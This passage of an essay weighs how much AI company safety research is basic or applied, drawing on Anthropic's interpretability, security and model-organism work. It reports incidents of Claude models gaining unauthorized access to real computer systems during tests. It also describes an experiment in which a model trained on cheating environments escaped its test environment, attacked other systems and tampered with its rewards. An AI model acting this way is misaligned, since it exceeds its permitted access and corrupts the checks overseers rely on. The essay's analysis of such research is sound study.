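Anthropic has also funded research that is clearly aimed at understanding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues in July 2026, borrows the idea of a global workspace from a theory of the human brain. On this theory, most of the brain's activity is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part becomes available for many purposes at once. People can describe this part, control it and use it to reason (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

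To look for something similar in a language model, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. An activation is a number that the network computes as it processes text. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged across many contexts. In simplified form:

effect on a word = average over contexts of (change in the word's later score ÷ small change in the activation)

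If a pattern of activations consistently makes the model more likely to mention spiders later, the lens identifies it as a thought about spiders that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that, together, these patterns work much like the brain's workspace.

People outside the company helped to test and improve the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research cannot settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

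Fixing a chatbot doesn't require a theory of consciousness, so the study is good evidence that a company will sometimes fund research on fundamental questions. The study also has possible uses, which would put it in Pasteur's cell. Anthropic, for instance, is using interpretability methods to find out whether its models realized that they were attacking real computer systems in several incidents. However, a single study can't show how much of the company's research is like this. Companies may also be particularly willing to publish interpretability research, which Delaney and colleagues considered relatively unproblematic to share.

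### Moving staff to security

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a large shift in employees' work. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages in making a model more capable, to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

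The security effort began in early April, before a report in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, though it was announced after that report. Anthropic says that one of its models had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its use of AI agents had outgrown its usual monitoring methods.

A university could hardly reassign its scientists this way, since their grants support particular projects. The episode therefore shows how much more control an employer has than a typical funder. It is weaker evidence that companies sacrifice basic research, because most of the people who moved had been building products. Anthropic says security took priority over other work, including research, where necessary, but doesn't say which research stopped.

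The incidents influenced what Anthropic studied next. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviour it saw. One is a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. Tests like this are mostly applied research because they look for a known fault.

Anthropic also asked, more generally, whether a model that learns to cheat during training becomes more likely to do harm elsewhere. It trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several publicly available models misbehaved less.

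This is a model organism, the kind of research that Delaney and colleagues thought companies would have little incentive to do. A series of embarrassing failures later gave companies an incentive. The result is useful to Anthropic, but other researchers can also learn something general from it about how training affects behaviour, which fits Kevles's view of practical sponsors. Anthropic had an interest in the answer, though, because it credits its own efforts against cheating with preventing worse behaviour in its released models.

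### Hiring, secrecy and cost

If safety researchers at companies do more applied work than those at universities, the companies may have diverted them from basic research, or may have hired people who already preferred applied work. The best test would be to compare how the research of people who joined a company changed with how it changed for people who turned down a similar offer. Companies have records of those offers, but outsiders can see only who accepted. The comparison would also have to include unpublished work.

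Secrecy can also make a company's publications unrepresentative of its research. A hypothetical company with 100 safety projects and 300 capabilities projects might publish 60 of its safety projects but only 20 of its capabilities projects, to avoid helping competitors. Safety would then account for three quarters of its papers but only a quarter of its projects. Publications could also misrepresent the balance between basic and applied safety research. A company might publish its theory of how models represent ideas but keep its defences against jailbreaks secret so that attackers can't study them. Its published safety research would then look more basic than its safety research as a whole.

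Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* used titles to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at the other two. One reader pointed out that the count omitted Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another argued that no count of published work could show how much of the companies' research is on safety, because they publish so little of their research on the most advanced language models. Finke thought that Anthropic might have begun to publicize more of its non-safety work.

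Companies can also change what they are willing to publish. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a report that the company may have held back research for competitive reasons. If a company publishes less of its applied work one year, its papers will look more basic even if nobody has changed projects.

A register of all research projects, including unpublished ones, would largely solve this problem. It would need to record each project's original purpose, the staff time and computing power it used, and whether the company allowed publication. Companies would be reluctant to release it, but independent auditors could examine it in confidence and publish the totals. Staff numbers would be a useful start. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone who works on making AI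 safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough figure, and it doesn't show how those people divide their time between fundamental questions and product safeguards.

Cost matters because expensive company research may add to university research without replacing it. Anthropic's cheating experiment used a large model and the company's own training environments, which no university could easily obtain. But Delaney and colleagues note that a university can do much interpretability research on smaller models. If a company hires a professor to continue that research, the world may gain less than the company's list of papers suggests. She may get better equipment, but her university loses her teaching and the students she would have supervised.

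To measure the gain, an analyst would need to know which projects required a company's models, data or computing budget, and what the researchers would have done otherwise. A fair test is more likely to be possible for fellowships and access to these resources than for employment. If a company had more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery, as the funder of a targeted call could, and then let outsiders compare the later work of the winners and losers, including unpublished work.
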